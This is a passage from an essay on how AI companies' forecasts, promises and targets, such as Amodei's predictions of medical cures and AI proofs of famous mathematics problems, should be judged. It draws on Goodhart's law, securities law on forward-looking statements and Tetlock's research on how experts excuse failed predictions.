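People use forecasts to plan, so only a forecast's accuracy matters. A partial success earns whatever credit the scoring rules set in advance, regardless of the value of any resulting cures. An outcome that is better than predicted also counts as an error, because people will have prepared for the wrong future.

A promise gives other people a claim on the speaker. If a company promises a cure for Parkinson's disease and cures malaria instead, it still owes something to people with Parkinson's. It should at least admit what it hasn't delivered and say what it will do about that. People can also promise only what they control. Amodei could promise that Anthropic will spend a certain sum on drug research, but nobody can promise that a drug will work.

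A target is meant to direct effort, so it should be judged by whether people achieved more with it than they would have without it. In 2003 the World Health Organization set out to have 3 million people in poorer countries on HIV treatment by the end of 2005. Only about 1.3 million were on treatment by then, and the total didn't approach 3 million until the end of 2007. The figure was wrong by more than half as a forecast, but it was probably a successful target, because the number of people on treatment had more than tripled in two years. New money from other programmes also contributed to that increase.

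Also in 2003, the director of the US National Cancer Institute, Andrew von Eschenbach, set a goal of eliminating suffering and death from cancer by 2015. The age-adjusted US cancer death rate fell by about a sixth over that period, or roughly 1.5% a year. That was close to the existing trend, so there is little sign that setting the goal sped up the decline.

A warning is meant to change what people do, so it can prevent what it predicts. Before 2000, engineers warned that computers would fail because they stored years as two digits. Companies and governments spent heavily on repairs, and few serious failures followed, so we can't tell from the outcome whether the engineers were right. A warning can also be justified when the danger is unlikely. A precaution that costs $1 million and prevents a loss of $100 million is worth taking if the chance of that loss is above 1%. To make a warning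 checkable, the speaker has to say what will happen if nobody acts.

A sceptical warning can also be partly right. In June 2026 more than 150 mathematicians signed the Leiden Declaration, warning governments not to "believe the hype" about AI in mathematics, according to Futurism's *Over 150 Mathematicians Warn Governments Not to "Believe the Hype" About AI*. They wrote that technology companies have a strong commercial incentive to exaggerate, and advised officials to consult experts instead of relying on press releases. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem three months later. Anyone who took the slogan as a forecast of slow progress was badly misled, but the advice about press releases is still sound.

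A pitch to investors is meant to raise money. Whether the speaker believed it and was open about the odds is a better measure of its fairness to them than the number of cures, because three cures out of ten might make the investors rich and ten cures by a rival might ruin them. Someone can sensibly invest in a 10% chance of an enormous profit after hearing that the chance is 10%. Mathematical results can also serve as a pitch. The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026) reports that Michael Harris of Columbia University, who helped write the Leiden Declaration, says AI companies use mathematics to attract investment.

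A statement can have several purposes. Amodei's November video was a pitch, but newspapers reported it as a forecast and some patients probably heard a promise. It seems fair to hold a speaker to every purpose a reasonable listener would have understood at the time. Someone who says in 2036 that a failed forecast was only an aspiration is choosing the standard after seeing the result.

### Solving the problem but missing the point

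A result can also meet a target in full without serving the purpose behind it. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 Fields Medal winners, including himself, on September 11, three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. The signatories accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they object to companies using those problems as a benchmark, because solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

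In the past, mathematicians could rarely solve a famous problem without a new idea, so a solution was a reliable sign of one. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the proof, often for years, until students could learn it from a textbook. AI can now supply a solution without this later work. Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods* quotes the mathematician Hugo Duminil-Copin, who said that being airdropped onto the summit of Everest is very different from climbing it. It also reports that the Navier–Stokes paper ran to 166 pages but contained little of the explanation that mathematicians usually provide.

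This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. The declaration is a criticism of the target, so it doesn't reduce the credit due to anyone who forecast the proofs. LEAP, for example, asked whether AI would help to solve a Millennium problem, not whether mathematicians would learn anything from the solution.

Some mathematicians also dispute what the real goal is. Timothy Gowers, who won a Fields Medal in 1998, explains his refusal to join the other medallists in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026). He agrees that people learn a lot from problems they fail to solve. At about the age of 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and began by looking at the gaps between cubes:

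Cubes: 1, 8, 27, 64, 125
Gaps: 7, 19, 37, 61
Gaps between the gaps: 12, 18, 24
And again: 6, 6

He found that the same thing happens with any power n, and that the constant at the end is always n! (here 3 × 2 × 1 = 6). He didn't prove the theorem, but he later understood polynomials much better than he otherwise would have.

However, Gowers thinks mathematicians differ in what they want. Some solve problems in order to understand, while others, including him, seek understanding mainly to solve problems. For the second group, a proof is closer to being the goal.

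Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) contains two further objections. Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, points out that mathematicians routinely rely on theorems they don't fully understand. Some human proofs, such as the classification of finite simple groups, are already too long for any one person to understand in full. Nguyen's employer is one of the competitors in this field, but his argument doesn't depend on who makes it. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters more than output. But he notes that universities have spent decades judging mathematicians by their publication lists, and finds it strange to blame machines for becoming good at what those institutions reward.

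The proofs may still serve the larger purpose later. The declaration describes a textbook account for graduate students as the ideal end of the process, so a forecaster could ask whether the Riemann proof will have one by 2036.

The objection is weaker in medicine. A patient whose cancer disappears has what they wanted even if nobody knows why the drug works, and doctors used anaesthetics long before anyone could explain them. The danger is that a measure can improve without patients getting better. An Alzheimer's drug might clear protein deposits from the brain without preserving memory. Finding tumours earlier can raise the five-year survival rate even if nobody lives any longer, because the five years are counted from an earlier diagnosis.

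### The case for leniency

Some aims are worth pursuing even at low odds. Suppose a funder backs 20 research projects at $10 million each, and each has an independent 5% chance of producing a benefit worth $1 billion. The funder spends $200 million for an expected benefit of $1 billion, but should expect about 19 failures and has a 36% chance of getting no success at all. A critic who counted only the failures would close a programme whose expected benefit is five times its cost. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy has called this approach "hits-based giving", because a few large successes have to make up for many failures.

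Harsh scoring can also make forecasters timid. If the press mocks every missed prediction and ignores people who make none, forecasters are safest saying nothing or predicting the obvious. Someone who privately thinks there is a 30% chance of an Alzheimer's prevention pill by 2036 may then keep quiet, even though health services could use that estimate.

Too much caution also does harm. In The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, Vamsi Pritham Pingali, a mathematician at the Indian Institute of Science, says that an OpenAI model "solved entire research programmes" and left young researchers little time to adapt. Better forecasts in 2025 might have helped some of them choose different topics.

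These are good reasons to be lenient about aims, but not about the odds a speaker states. The funder can say openly that each project has a 5% chance of success, and will have forecast well if one in 20 succeeds. A proper scoring rule doesn't penalise such a forecast for being bold. These reasons don't excuse telling the public that a project will succeed because "will" attracts more money than "5%".

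### The case against leniency

Investors tend to fund the boldest version of a claim. Transformer reports that more than $70 billion went into applying AI to the life sciences between 2020 and 2024. Jory Bell, who invests in AI-driven biology at Playground Global, fears that companies that raise fortunes by promising to cure all disease may end up "poisoning the well" if the cures don't arrive. More modest projects, including some that work, would then also struggle to get funding.

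The claim can also influence policy. Amodei wants drug regulators to be ready for treatments that work extremely well, and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has called on the US government to streamline drug testing and approval. Faster approval will save lives if AI produces such drugs, but if most of them are ordinary, looser rules could let more weak or unsafe drugs through. Three real cures would not undo that harm, so legislators need to know how likely AI is to produce excellent drugs before they change the rules.

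Patients may have the most to lose. Emma Pierson, an AI professor at Berkeley whom Amodei once mentored, has a mutation that gives her roughly a one in four chance of breast cancer. She has written that she would wait longer for a cure, and even lose her fertility, if the delay allowed a more careful approach to AI. People with such mutations may have to decide whether to have preventive surgery and when to have children. A prediction of a cure within ten years gives them a reason to postpone surgery, but anyone who postpones it and then develops cancer can't undo that decision.

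People also tend to remember successes and forget misses. Suppose an enthusiast makes 20 bold predictions, each with a 10% chance of coming true, and two do. If the public remembers 80% of successes but only 10% of misses, it will recall about 1.6 successes and 1.8 misses, and the enthusiast will seem to be right 47% of the time instead of 10%. Critics who collect only failures make forecasters look less accurate than they are. Giving half marks for near misses would improve the enthusiast's reputation further, unless someone had kept a full list of the predictions.

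### Amodei's admission

In August 2026 Amodei judged his industry by the standard for promises. The investor Gavin Baker had said that Amodei's warnings about AI were feeding a public backlash, especially against data centres. Amodei replied on X that he had balanced risks and benefits about equally in his messages, and that the real problem was a lack of trust in companies, governments and the technology industry. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings, says public backlash reflects ‘crisis in trust’* quotes him as saying that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, is that "we haven’t yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world", and that this is "totally on us".

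He also wrote that the claim that AI will cure cancer had become a cliché and that most people thought it deceptive. "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer," he said.

The Next Web reports that, in response, an OpenAI employee doubted that cures would be enough, since drug companies regularly deliver medical advances yet remain among the least trusted businesses. She expected people to judge AI companies on prices, lobbying and who ends up with the power as well. Fidji Simo, an adviser to OpenAI, supported Amodei and complained that people often assume smarter models will lead directly to cures. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI chief, focused on Amodei's defence of regulation and said that regulation often serves well-funded industry groups.

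None of Amodei's medical deadlines had passed when he made the admission, so it doesn't mean his forecasts had failed. But a company that has used a promise to raise money and public expectations can owe people an account of its progress before the deadline, and he gave one.

It fits badly with what came next. In the same August exchange, Amodei said he expected the first glimpses of results in medicine within months and didn't want to make empty promises before then, according to Profile's *Кризис доверия к ИИ исправит создание лекарства от рака, заявили в Anthropic*. Twelve weeks later, the video told investors that four kinds of illness would become relics. In between, Anthropic had announced that it was starting its own drug discovery, and by November it had bought several biotechnology start-ups and reportedly opened a laboratory, according to Kalinic's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises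 'Age of Miracles'*. These are signs of serious effort but not medical results, so the November statement came too early by the standard Amodei had set in August.

### What US law says about optimistic statements

Rami Elghandour, a biotechnology executive whom Kalinic quotes, called the claims in the video "insane things to say in an IPO pitch". An IPO (initial public offering) is a company's first sale of shares to the public. Marcus (2026), in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*, compares the video to the claims of Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos. But the case in which a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors in 2022 was largely about what her company's technology could already do. Amodei was talking about the future, and US securities law treats statements about the future differently.

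Courts generally dismiss claims based on vague praise, which lawyers call *puffery*, because no reasonable investor would rely on it. "An age of miracles" might qualify. A prediction that names a disease and a date is more specific, although a court would look at the context. The law therefore has the same weakness as late marking, since a vague speaker runs less risk than a precise one.

A company can also help protect itself by stating the particular reasons why a prediction might fail, because a court may find that the prediction, read together with those warnings, did not mislead anyone. Disclaimers that could apply to any business offer less protection, and a warning about the future does not excuse a false statement about the present.

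Congress added a statutory protection in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. Under section 27A of the Securities Act of 1933 (15 U.S.C. § 77z-2), investors generally can't win a private lawsuit over a forward-looking statement in either of two situations:

- The company identified the statement as forward-looking and added meaningful warnings.
- The investors can't prove that the speaker actually knew it was false.

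The section excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering. Investors in an established company can compare a bold prediction with years of public accounts and past announcements, but buyers in an initial offering have much less to compare it with.

Optimistic statements at an IPO can still be lawful under the exclusion, which removes one defence but leaves the ordinary rules in place, including those on puffery and cautionary language. An honest opinion is not unlawful just because it turns out to be wrong, though it can mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis. A court would therefore consider what the speaker believed, knew and disclosed in 2026 much more than whether AI had cured three diseases or ten by 2036.

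### "I was almost right"

When a prediction's deadline passes, the person who made it usually gets to explain what happened. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock reported that many experts on world politics defended their failed forecasts when he reminded them of them. Those who had been very confident, and those who explained events with one big idea, did so most often. Experts whose forecasts had come true were much less interested in how easily things could have gone the other way. Three of the defences are likely to come up in arguments about AI.

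One defence is that the prediction was almost right. Experts who had expected hardliners to keep control of the Soviet Union could point out that the coup of August 1991 nearly succeeded. This is fair if there is independent evidence of how close the outcome was, and if the speaker would also admit to a lucky success. Daniel Litt lost his bet on the Riemann hypothesis with six weeks to go, and could say that he almost won. Matt Schwartz could have said the same if the proof had appeared six weeks after the deadline. Either would be right about the margin, but that shouldn't change the result. A sceptic shouldn't get to change the result either. Alpöge's account of directing the work supports the claim that AI would not prove the hypothesis without human help, but not the claim that AI could contribute nothing.

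Another defence is that only the timing was wrong. That is reasonable if the speaker gave a range of dates and the event fell just outside it, or if nobody's plans depended on the date. The defence would be weak for Amodei's prediction about cancer, because he expects human science to eliminate most cancer this century anyway, so the early date is most of what his prediction adds.

Sceptics who thought AI was decades away from solving famous problems are in the same position. Few of them said it would never happen. They disputed how soon it would, and they were wrong. If they want credit for expecting a solution eventually, Amodei should get the same credit if a cure arrives in 2060.

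The last defence is that a necessary condition was never met. This is legitimate if the speaker stated the condition beforehand and other people can check it. Amodei stated his condition, the arrival of powerful AI, in his 2024 essay, and a named judge could decide whether it has been met. Slow clinical trials would be a poor excuse, because his prediction already allowed for them.

Sam Altman's post from September 2025 is a harder case. He wrote that "maybe with 10GW of compute" (computers drawing 10 gigawatts of power) AI could work out how to cure cancer. Transformer notes that the world's AI data centres already draw an estimated 30 gigawatts. Altman could reasonably reply that nobody has devoted 10 of them to cancer. If someone does and AI still doesn't find a cure, he could point out that he said only "maybe".

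Sceptics can use this defence if they were talking only about the AI of the time. Litt said in January 2026 that models were then at about "the level of a contest problem". Alberto says in *The Month AI Conquered Math* that this judgement was out of date by May, but Litt was describing existing models, so he didn't make a forecast that failed. The same is true of Leslie Ann Goldberg of Oxford, who said in support of the Leiden Declaration that "current automated techniques" can produce unreliable arguments that look like proofs. But sceptics who use this defence can't also cite their remarks as evidence of what AI will be able to do in ten years.

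Gowers offers no defence. His group at Cambridge had tried to get computers to prove interesting theorems by studying how people find proofs, and language models learned to prove them without the group's insights. He writes that this removed one of the main reasons for the work. He says the group had always known this could happen but was surprised by how quickly it did.
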